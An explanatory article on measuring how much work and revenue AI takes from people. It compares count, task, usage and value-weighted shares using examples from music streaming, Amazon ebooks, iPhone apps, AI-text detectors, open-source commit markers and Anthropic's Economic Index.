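# Measuring AI Displacement by Value Captured Rather Than Output Volume

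## Why the count and the value of AI output diverge

On peak days, more than half of the tracks that the French music-streaming service Deezer receives are fully AI-generated, Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Those tracks draw between 1 and 3% of Deezer's streams. Their share of royalties is probably smaller, because Deezer pays nothing for streams it judges fraudulent, and it judged up to 85% of the AI tracks' 2025 streams to be fraudulent.

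Either figure could be used to answer how much of the music business AI has taken over, but they differ by more than a factor of ten. Similar gaps exist in books and software. These gaps matter for measuring displacement, which means AI taking over work or sales that would otherwise have earned people money. People quote output counts because they are easy to collect and available early, but whether a count indicates displacement depends on how much the counted items earn.

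### Four shares and what each is a share of

Researchers use four kinds of share, often under the single name "AI's share". Each has a different denominator.

| Measure | Question | The whole that AI has a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Count share | How much does AI make? | All units in a market: titles, tracks, commits, apps |
| Task share | How much work does AI touch? | All the tasks in a job, or in the economy |
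| Usage share | How much do people use the tools, and for what? | All use of an AI tool, in conversations, tokens or users |
| Value-weighted share | Who gets the money? | All the revenue, pay, attention or stakes in a market |

A count share gives an unheard song the same weight as a hit. It also requires choosing a unit, which is harder than it sounds. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, ask whether songs should be measured by duration or complexity, and whether an AI song should count the same as one by Taylor Swift.

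A task share can describe what AI could do or what people already do with it. Anthropic compared the two in its work on labor market impacts, weighting tasks by the time they take and occupations by how many people hold them. On the theoretical measure, language models could perform tasks that make up 94% of computer and mathematical work and 90% of office and administrative work. The observed measure comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Neither measures displacement, since a programmer can hand half of a task to a model and keep the job, the salary and the responsibility.

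Usage shares are the easiest figures to misread. In Anthropic's data for February 2026, coding was the largest use of Claude at 35%, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. That is a share of a million sampled Claude conversations, so it would stay at 35% if every customer doubled their use. A later edition of the same series (Anthropic, 2026) covers chat, Anthropic's Cowork product and traffic from software developers, but its figures are still shares of Claude use. Many usage shares count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that vendors bill for. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, observes in *AI Dark Output* that a million tokens might hold junk or a legal document.

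A value-weighted share counts each unit by the revenue, pay, attention or stakes attached to it. The weight is a choice, and people often pick one they can observe. In music, streams are a fair stand-in for money because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay pro rata, so an artist's share of royalties follows their share of total streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. By that measure, Apple Music looks much like Deezer. One of its executives said in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service are wholly AI-made, but they get under 0.5% of the listening.

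### The arithmetic that links count to value

Suppose a market holds N units and AI made a fraction s of them, so that s is the count share. The average human-made unit earns v. Write r for the relative value per unit, the average value of an AI-made unit divided by the average value of a human-made one, so that the average AI-made unit earns r·v. AI's units then earn s·N·r·v between them and the human-made units earn (1 − s)·N·v. Divide AI's earnings by the total, and N and v cancel:

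value share = s·r / (s·r + 1 − s)

As a hypothetical example, if AI makes half the units (s = 50%) and each earns a twentieth as much as a human-made unit (r = 0.05), AI's share of the money is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.5), or about 5%.

The same identity is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of value equal r times the odds of count. A researcher who knows both shares can therefore solve for r. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and found that books with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles and 11.3% of revenue. Those shares give odds of 0.25 and 0.127, so r is about 0.51, which means the average such book earned about half as much as the average other book.

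How AI's value share responds to the count depends heavily on r:

| Count share s | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 83% | 98% | 99% |

When r is 0.05, AI needs more than 95% of the units to take half the revenue. The columns are not forecasts, though, because r changes when s does. If someone uploads a million more AI tracks and no one plays them, s rises, r falls, and the value share does not change. r can also rise without AI sellers earning more, if human-made products lose revenue.

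The identity also requires that s and the value share describe the same set of units, and in published pairs of figures they often don't. Deezer's upload figure counts new tracks, while its stream figure covers the whole catalogue, including decades of older songs. Putting 50% and 1–3% into the formula gives an r between 0.01 and 0.03. That is too low for comparing new AI tracks with new human ones, because new human tracks also compete with the back catalogue.

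### Why the average AI-made unit earns less

The identity is only bookkeeping. To explain the gap between count and value, one has to explain r.

The count and value of AI output diverge largely because a few hits take most of the money in creative products and software, while most products earn next to nothing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that about 79% of new iPhone apps were already collecting fewer than ten ratings in their first three months at the start of 2025, and that this share then rose to 86%. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) use a standard demand model in which a book's sales grow exponentially with its appeal. A book four points higher on the model's appeal scale sells about 55 times as many copies, and no one can tell beforehand which book that will be.

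In a hypothetical market of 1,000 titles, half are AI-made. Twenty titles are hits that earn $100,000 each, and the other 980 earn $100 each. If people wrote all twenty hits, AI would have 50% of the titles but 2.4% of the revenue. If two of the twenty hits were among AI's 500 titles, its share of revenue would rise to 11.9%.

Concentration alone doesn't push r below 1, because AI's shares of output and value would match on average if AI-made products were as likely as human ones to become hits. But concentration makes r depend almost entirely on AI's share of the best sellers, and AI is underrepresented there so far. In the Amazon sample, books with substantial AI text were 20% of all titles but 10% of the best-selling 5%. Concentration also makes r unstable, since a value share based on one quarter's hits can change a lot by the next quarter even if AI's capabilities don't.

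AI output also appears first where publishing is cheap and easy. Amazon's self-publishing service has no gatekeeper and charges almost nothing to list a book. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the influx as largely an Amazon phenomenon, and registrations of literary works at the US Copyright Office barely moved between 2020 and 2024, from 152,000 to 156,000 a year. Easier entry brings in projects that nobody would have bothered with before, so the new books would sell less on average even if the tool were as good as a human writer. The revised version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that differences between authors account for most of the gap in use between AI-containing books and the rest. A low r therefore mostly reflects who has adopted the tool and is weak evidence about its quality.

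Users' attention doesn't grow just because there is more to look at. Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet each month's new apps received no more ratings in total than before. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra apps are poor or that users have no time to find them, but can't separate the two explanations with their data. Dilution is the fall in revenue or attention per product when products multiply faster than demand. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit over AI training, Judge Chhabria singled out market dilution as a theory that could decide such cases, but noted that the evidence for it was missing from that one. Dilution lowers r only if it affects AI-made products more than human-made ones, which is likely where the AI products are the newest and have no reviews or following.

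Attention is also scarce inside firms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every employee hour by August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents thus work about 86% of the total hours, but they would account for half of the value if an agent hour were worth a sixth of an employee hour.

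Finally, platforms filter what they recommend. Deezer removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its algorithmic and editorial recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and Spotify has said it will do the same with AI artists, as The Ankler, an entertainment-industry newsletter, reported. In a Deezer-commissioned survey, 97% of 9,000 people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, so sound alone is unlikely to explain the low r. Part of it results from company policies, which the companies could reverse.

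One stock-image marketplace that welcomed AI built its own image generator, required sellers to label AI images, and in December 2022 allowed those images in some of its markets but not others. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses the markets that stayed closed to AI as a control group. In the markets that admitted AI, the number of new images per month rose by about 78% and total sales by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell. Any given image became less likely to sell, but buyers did choose AI images, and because the platform charges the same price for every image, those sales brought in as much money per image as any others.

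### Whose money counts as AI's

Value captured is the money a seller or worker receives. It excludes the benefit to buyers, which economists measure as consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. "AI's share" of the value captured can still mean the revenue of vendors who sell AI models and tools, the revenue of sellers who use AI to make something else, or the pay that human workers have lost.

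SemiAnalysis gives an example in which the count and the value of AI output diverge. A firm used to buy a $10,000 human-resources service from an outside provider. In one scenario, it buys the same service for $10,000 from a provider that runs on AI. In another, it does the job in-house with $10 of tokens. The workers who used to do the job lose the same pay in both. The provider that runs on AI collects $10,000 in the first scenario. In the second, there is no outside provider, the AI vendor takes in $10, and the firm keeps $9,990. Measured by service providers' revenue, AI captures the whole market in the first scenario and none of it in the second, where the AI vendor's revenue is a thousandth of the old market.

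The three can also move in different directions in real markets. Vendors collect little from most of their users; Coyle and Poquiz estimated that around 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying in 2025. Sellers can earn a lot. In the Amazon sample, eight books with substantial AI text under one byline brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's commission. On the image marketplace, the number of active sellers rose by 88% while the number working without AI fell by 23%, and Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg's view that the less competitive of them are "being squeezed out". The loss may show up before any sale. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a study of the artwork site Pixiv, found that after an image generator launched, illustrators who did not take up AI as a main tool posted less and their posts drew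 fewer bookmarks. Comic artists, who have to keep a style consistent from panel to panel, were hurt less.

The main objection to weighting by value is that when AI makes something cheap, the revenue shrinks even if AI has taken the work. SemiAnalysis imagines the price of a basic will falling from $150 to $0.50. Suppose lawyers used to draft 1,000 of these a year, and AI now drafts 900 while lawyers draft the other 100 at the old price. AI earns $450 of the $15,450 total, a value-weighted share of 2.9%, but lawyers have lost 90% of their income from wills. AI's share of the count, 90%, is a much better guide to displacement here. One remedy is to use base-year weights, which value each unit at its price before AI entered the market, instead of current weights, which use today's prices. At $150 a will, AI's share is 90%. But base-year weights overstate displacement when a low price creates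 new demand. If a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people will run one before every project, and valuing them all at $2,000 would record lost income that researchers never earned.

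## Deciding what counts as AI-made, and as a share of what

To compute any of these shares, a researcher has to list the units in a market and decide which are AI-made, and both choices can change the result substantially. Reimers and Waldfogel put AI's share of new ebook titles on Amazon above 60% during 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues put it at 20% for 2023 to early 2026. The estimates cover different years, but the teams also counted different sets of books and used different rules for calling a book AI-made.

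### Where to draw the line

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say. A person may plot a story that a model then writes, or write up a plot that came from a model. Most detection software examines only the prose, so it would classify the second story as human-written. How the work is divided matters for displacement because a model that polishes an author's draft takes work from a copy editor, if from anyone, while a model that writes the draft takes it from an author.

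Even for prose alone, a count needs a cutoff. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that splits a chapter into short windows and labels each one. A book's score was the share of its windows with any label other than human-written, and a score above 25% made its AI text "substantial". Other cutoffs give other shares of the same 14,419 novels:

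| Rule for calling a novel AI-made | Share of titles |
|---|---|
| Any flagged window | 37.1% |
| More than 10% of windows flagged | 24.9% |
| More than 25% flagged | 20.0% |
| More than 50% flagged | 15.0% |

A researcher could avoid the cutoff by counting each book in proportion to its score, so that a novel with 40% of its windows flagged adds 0.4 to the total. The shares at the published cutoffs imply that AI's share would then be between 10% and 19%. This still wouldn't be the share of words that AI wrote, because a window that AI only helped with counts as much as one it wrote outright.

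Reimers and Waldfogel used the loosest rule, counting a book as AI if any of the text they tested was not fully human. They tested only a 1,000-word preview of each book, which can miss AI text in later chapters. Fewer than 5% of the previews mixed human and AI text, so a stricter cutoff would have changed little. In 17% of the full novels, by contrast, some of the text was flagged, but no more than 25% of it.

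Human drafts that AI has edited are the hardest to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model rewrite 642 published abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. Of the rewrites of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the question. A university that allows AI editing would call them false accusations, but a count of text that AI has touched should include every rewrite, and by that standard GPTZero missed most of them. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks class any human text that a model has edited as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so they left Pangram out of that comparison.

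### How accurate detectors are

A detector gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, but it also raises the false-negative rate, the share of AI texts that it misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both on 1,992 human passages (novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews) and on matching passages from each of four AI models. With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found:

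| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little only because it called nearly everything AI.

The best detectors still identify undisguised AI text well. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human documents. General-purpose models now match it with a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human document. These models can also be much cheaper, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costing about $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. That matters for market research because the cost of detection limited Chakrabarty and colleagues to a sample of 15,000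 novels.

Disguised text is harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research group, showed models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed between 10% and 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. "Humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection, can make detectors miss far more. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, a humanizer called StealthGPT got roughly half of the AI passages past GPTZero but few past Pangram. When Karr and colleagues used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI rewrites. So an accuracy figure applies to one version of a detector and one way of producing text. If the sellers who disguise their text are also the ones who market it well, detectors understate AI's share most among the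 text that sells best.

Detectors also disagree about real-world text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero flagged 402, about a fifth fewer than Pangram, even with its "mixed" verdicts counted as AI.

Looser rules for what counts as AI-made produce more false positives. Suppose a novel has 200 windows and a detector wrongly flags one human window in 2,500, the false-positive rate Chakrabarty and colleagues report for whole texts. If the errors are independent, about 8% of wholly human novels would have at least one flagged window and so count as containing AI text, but almost none would pass a 25% cutoff. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports a similar effect in essays that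 applicants to a US master's program wrote before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted as AI.

### Correcting the count for detector error

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. The units it flags include the AI-made units that it catches and the human-made units that it flags by mistake:

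observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of AI-made units that the detector catches, or one minus the false-negative rate. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Take a detector with a 2% false-positive rate and a 90% true-positive rate. The denominator is 0.88, and the correction works out as follows:

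| Observed AI share | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 3% | 1.1% |

When the detector flags 50% of units as AI-made, it misses about six AI-made units for every human-made unit it wrongly flags. Both errors are few compared with the units it classifies correctly, so correcting for them raises the estimated AI share by less than a tenth of its value. When it flags 3%, most of the flagged units are human-made, and the correction lowers the estimate by almost two thirds. The two kinds of error cancel when this detector flags about 17% of units.

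The correction therefore matters most where AI is rare, which so far has been among top sellers. It also depends heavily on the false-positive rate there. With the same 90% true-positive rate, an observed 3% becomes 2.2% if the false-positive rate is 1%, and zero if it is 3%. A researcher could learn almost nothing from a stream share of 1 to 3%, like Deezer's, if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-made music. With a false-positive rate near zero, which the best text detectors achieve, the only correction left is a small upward one for missed text.

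Revenue shares need more care, because misclassifying a hit changes the result more than misclassifying an unsold title. In the earlier hypothetical market of 1,000 titles, people wrote all twenty hits and AI titles earned 2.4% of the revenue. If a detector wrongly flags one hit, AI's apparent share rises to 7.1%. Correcting for the detector's average error rate doesn't solve this problem. But because there are few hits, a researcher can run a second detector on each one or look into who wrote it.

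Researchers usually estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on work that predates ChatGPT, which AI almost certainly didn't write. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants in those years, and Pangram from 0.3%. True-positive rates are harder to estimate because nobody knows which recent work is AI-made, so researchers take them from benchmarks, where the AI text is often easier to catch than what people submit or sell.

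Error rates also differ between kinds of text. Pangram flagged 2% of chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Theologians may use AI more, but Karr and colleagues also found that detector scores rise with long words and academic vocabulary. Applying one error rate to both fields could make a difference in style look like a difference in AI use.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, scored 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated false-positive rates separately by detector, language, domain type, text length and how well linked the site was. They used the older pages to measure false positives and labelled benchmarks to measure what the detectors missed. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that accounts for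 uncertainty in the error rates.

Reimers and Waldfogel checked their detector's results against an estimate based only on release counts. They assumed that AI caused all the growth in Amazon book releases since 2022, so they calculated AI's share as the month's releases above the 2022 monthly average, divided by that month's total. Releases went from about 100,000 a month to over 300,000, which implies an AI share of around two thirds, close to what the detector found. The check fails if many authors who would have published anyway switch to AI, since that raises AI's share without adding books.

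### What disclosure and platform labels leave out

Asking people whether they used AI is easy, but many have reasons to hide it. Applicants to the master's program had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, and in 2025 GPTZero classed at least one essay from 56% of them as primarily AI-written. None of the 14,419 novels came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. People have less reason to hide AI use in anonymous surveys, and Reimers and Waldfogel cite one from April 2025 in which 45% of 1,229 authors said they used AI to assist with their work. But "assist" could mean anything from finding a title to drafting every chapter, so the 45% isn't a share of AI-made books.

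Platform labels come from sellers' declarations or the platform's own detector, so they have the weaknesses of whichever source they use. They also depend on how the platform defines AI-made. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text, even if they edited it heavily afterwards, but not AI-assisted text. It doesn't show the declarations to buyers, so outsiders can't count them. Deezer's published count covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so it leaves out a song that a person wrote and an AI voice sings. Once a platform stops recommending the tracks it labels, as Deezer has, sellers have a reason to avoid being labeled, and the platform's count can fall while AI output grows.

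### The traces that coding agents leave

Software offers more exact evidence. Programmers save changes to a project in batches called commits, and many coding agents (AI programs that carry out whole programming tasks) add a line to the commit naming themselves as co-author. A computer can count these lines with few false positives.

For *Who's Writing Open Source Code*, the industry analyst firm RedMonk searched 15 widely used open-source projects for such markers and found them on fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, 4.13% of commits had an explicit AI marker in a much wider set, the 5,682 code repositories behind the most heavily used open-source packages. The monthly share in that set rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Searching RedMonk's 15 projects for the same full set of markers gives only 1.05%, so the choice of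 projects explains most of the gap. Marked commits are also unevenly spread across the wider set. Ten repositories supplied 41% of the year's total, and more than half of the active ones had none.

All of these figures are lower bounds. Developers can switch the markers off, and AI autocomplete leaves no trace, as is the case with code that someone copies from a chatbot and commits under their own name. Growth in the markers is also hard to interpret, because it can come from more use of AI or from a shift towards tools that add markers. Commits marked by Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026 and accounted for most of that winter's increase.

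Counting projects instead of commits gives much higher percentages. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for marked commits and for files that configure or instruct a coding agent. They estimated that 22–29% of the projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026, and 32–38% by the end of May.

The two sets of numbers are more consistent than they seem, because a project counts as an adopter even if agents do little of its work, whereas the commit share counts every change. Within the heavily used packages, 15.4% of the repositories active in July 2026 had at least one marked commit, nearly three times the share of commits. Robbes and colleagues also counted instruction files, and their adopters skew towards younger projects. Neither number is the share of code that AI writes. A commit can change one line or ten thousand, and the commits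 that agents helped with were larger than those by people alone. Measuring the share of code takes a classifier, which is how researchers estimated that AI writes 29% of US Python functions.

### Choosing the market

The choice of denominator can hide a surge. Besides the nearly flat copyright registrations, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of ISBNs, the identifiers publishers buy for each edition, fell in 2024 while monthly ebook releases on Amazon climbed. The surge appeared in ISBN counts only in 2025, according to statistics from Bowker, the US ISBN agency, reported by Publishers Weekly (2026).

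| What the count covers | Period | New titles |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright registrations, literary works | 2020 to 2024 | 152,000 to 156,000 a year |
| ISBNs, as Reimers and Waldfogel report them | 2023 to 2024 | 2.74 million to 2.37 million a year |
| Traditionally published books with ISBNs | 2024 to 2025 | 602,000 to 642,000 a year |
| Self-published books with ISBNs | 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 million to over 3.5 million a year |
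| English-language ebooks on Amazon | 2022 to late 2025 | about 100,000 to over 300,000 a month |

The registries miss the surge because people who publish themselves on Amazon, unlike traditional publishers, often don't register copyright or buy ISBNs. Those who use AI have one less reason to register, since the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person determined enough of the expression. The missing books are therefore disproportionately AI-made, so a registry understates AI's share as well as the total. Even after the jump in the ISBN count, many ebooks still have no ISBN, according to Jane Friedman's *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US*.

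Even series from the same agency may not match. The figures in Publishers Weekly imply about 3.1 million ISBN titles in 2024, compared with 2.37 million in the other series. Combining the lower 2024 total with the 2025 total from Publishers Weekly would give growth of more than 70%, whereas Bowker's own figure is 32.5%.

The choice of what to include matters just as much within one data source. In the web study, AI text was on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Each snapshot in the study also covers every page then online, including old ones, so its 24% is lower than AI's share of newly written pages would be. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, 6.8% of commits had AI markers, but the figure is 0.9% without the repositories that Microsoft's own organizations run.

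To measure displacement, the market should contain the products that buyers would accept in place of one another, because that is where an AI-made product can take a sale from a human-made one. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria asked whether AI-generated and human-written books compete in the same markets. Many new AI travel guides would not take sales from romance novelists, so AI's share of all ebooks is a poor measure of the effect on those novelists' income. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new travel ebooks in the peak month of 2025 was nine times that of 2022, the fastest growth of any category. Comics and graphic novels had the lowest share of AI titles.

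The AI share also depends on whether products that hardly anyone buys are counted, which explains some of the gap between the 60% and 20% figures for Amazon ebooks. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled from all new releases. Chakrabarty and colleagues covered only self-published genre fiction and dropped every title whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, which removed books with practically no sales. Most AI books attract very few readers, so that filter probably removed a larger share of AI titles than of human ones. The 60% is the better measure of AI's share of new books, and the 20% is closer to its share of books that compete for sales.

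## Measuring the share of work tasks that AI does

Most paid work, unlike books and songs, doesn't come in units that a researcher can list. Economists therefore estimate how much of it AI does by counting tasks and calculating AI's share of them.

### How to build a task share

Most task shares are based on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in around 800 occupations. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) uses 18,797 of these tasks.

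The researcher then marks each task for theoretical or observed exposure. Theoretical exposure covers the tasks that AI could do. For this measure, Anthropic's study of labor market impacts used scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 gave a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, half a point if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A full score therefore means that a model could speed up the work, not necessarily take it over. Observed exposure covers only tasks with recorded AI use. Authorizing drug refills is fully exposed on Eloundou and colleagues' scale, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can keep a feasible task out of the records.

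The last step is to add the marks up, and the result depends on the weights. For a job with n tasks, let a be 1 for every task that AI can do (or does) and 0 for the others. Let h be a task's share of working time, p the rate at which AI succeeds at it, and w the hourly rate it would command if someone did nothing else. Four versions of the share are then:

unweighted share = sum of a / n

time-weighted share = sum of h·a

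effective share = sum of h·a·p

pay-weighted share = sum of h·w·a·p / sum of h·w

Suppose an insurance clerk works 40 hours a week on three tasks:

| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Can AI do it? | Do people use AI for it? | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a database | 20 | $20 | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Answering written queries | 12 | $40 | Yes | No | |
| Settling disputes by phone | 8 | $60 | No | No | |

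The clerk earns $1,360 a week. AI's share of the job could be any of the following:

| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, unweighted | 2 of 3 tasks | 67% |
| Observed, unweighted | 1 of 3 tasks | 33% |
| Observed, weighted by time | 20 of 40 hours | 50% |
| Observed, weighted by time and success | 50% × 80% | 40% |
| Observed, weighted by time, success and pay | $320 of $1,360 | 24% |

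AI does the clerk's longest task, which is also the lowest paid, so weighting tasks by time raises the observed share, while weighting them by pay lowers it.

Few datasets have a separate pay rate for each task. Researchers usually give every hour in an occupation the same median wage, so pay affects the result only when they combine occupations. If the clerk's firm employs ten such clerks and two lawyers who earn $170 an hour and whose work AI doesn't do, AI covers 33% of the firm's hours. It covers 20% of the payroll at the clerks' average wage of $34, but 12% at the separate task rates. A single wage per occupation overstates AI's share of pay when AI does the lower-paid parts of a job and understates it when AI does the higher-paid parts.

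As with any task share, none of these figures is the fraction of clerks who will lose their jobs.

### Coverage in the Anthropic Economic Index

For the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, Anthropic uses Claude to sort samples of Claude conversations by O*NET task. In the first edition, with data from January 2025, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the sample, and about 4% had at least three quarters. By the January 2026 edition, the share of occupations with at least a quarter had risen to 49% (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*).

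The 49% measures how widely people have tried Claude. A task counts as covered if it appears in as few as 15 conversations in a sample, and the November 2025 sample held a million. Workers may still do almost all of that task themselves. The figure also pools every edition, so it cannot fall. It barely changed with the February 2026 sample, in which Anthropic (2026) found very few tasks that had not appeared before.

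Appel and colleagues' remedy is effective coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. They multiply each task's success rate by its share of the worker's time, adjusted for how often the task comes up, and add the results. This is the effective share from the clerk example, and it changes which jobs look most affected:

- Data-entry keyers move up. Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, but it usually succeeds at the largest, which is reading documents and entering the data.
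- Radiologists move up because interpreting images and writing reports on them fill most of their day.
- Microbiologists move down. Claude covers half of their tasks, but their hands-on laboratory work takes the most time.
- Teachers and software developers also move down, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the edition.

Effective coverage estimates the work that AI could displace better than a plain count of tasks does, but its inputs are weak. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded and estimated how long the tasks take people. Users also tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to succeed at, which inflates the success rate. Appel and colleagues found that among requests through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Those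 rates are mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models handle long tasks better. Matching a conversation to an occupation also doesn't show whether the user works in it, since someone who asks Claude to explain a scan may be a patient.

The ranking of software developers is also doubtful because effective coverage uses only conversations in the chat product, and coding has been moving from there to the API. Observed exposure, the measure in Anthropic's labor market study, includes the API. It counts a task as covered if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks on which Claude only assists get half. Computer programmers rank first on this measure, at 75%, and data-entry keyers reach 67%. Claude covers 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical work as a whole, while 94% are theoretically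 exposed. Three in ten workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have no coverage.

Some evidence suggests that observed exposure carries information that theoretical exposure lacks. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, an occupation's job growth between 2024 and 2034, as projected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, is 0.6 points lower. Theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship with projected growth. But the relationship is slight, and it is with forecast rather than actual job growth. Measuring what has happened to jobs and pay in exposed occupations requires employment data.

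These figures cover only Anthropic's customers. More than a third of Claude conversations are about coding, but only about 4% of US workers have computing jobs. The figures exclude work done with ChatGPT, Gemini or an in-house model, so observed exposure is a lower bound on AI use in any occupation where workers prefer another vendor. Anthropic last updated the index's main page on June 26, 2026.

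### Whether tokens are a fair proxy for value

Usage shares count every conversation equally, whether it is about a haiku or a merger. Conversations could instead be weighted by tokens, which vendors record for every request. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic tested whether token use rises with the value of work by matching work-related conversations to occupations and comparing token use with wages. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the lowest-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the best-paid group, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Together, these differences multiply to 2.05, which accounts for nearly the whole gap.

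For some pairs of occupations, conversations about the higher-paid occupation's tasks use more tokens. Marketing managers earn $80 an hour and editors $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens. Weighting by tokens would give a conversation about a pharmacist's tasks one twentieth of the weight of one about a statistical assistant's. Weighting by hourly wage would give it almost three times the weight, so the two methods differ by a factor of more than 50.

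The number of tokens a conversation uses depends on the kind of output. Conversations that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Anthropic attributes about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens to the mix of outputs, because people in better-paid work ask for outputs that take more tokens. A pharmacist's question may need only a short answer, even when a lot depends on it.

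Tokens also differ in price, and Anthropic does not adjust its counts for which model produced them. Its larger Opus models cost more per token than its others. In Anthropic's February data, customers choose Opus more often for better-paid work, and its share rises by 1.5 percentage points in the chat product and 2.8 points on the API with each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage. Spending therefore probably rises faster with wages than token counts do, which makes it the better weight where the data are available. The token comparison also leaves out Claude Code.

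The wage side of the test is also imperfect, because the value of a conversation depends on how many hours it saves as well as on the hourly wage. Anthropic's average task value is the mean hourly wage of the US workers who do the tasks that appear in Claude conversations. It fell from $49.3 in November 2025 to $47.9 in February 2026 as more people asked about sports results and the weather, which few of them would have hired anyone to look up.

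Token counts are therefore a fair guide to the cost of AI work and a rough guide to its value for comparing broad groups of occupations, but they are a poor weight for any single occupation.

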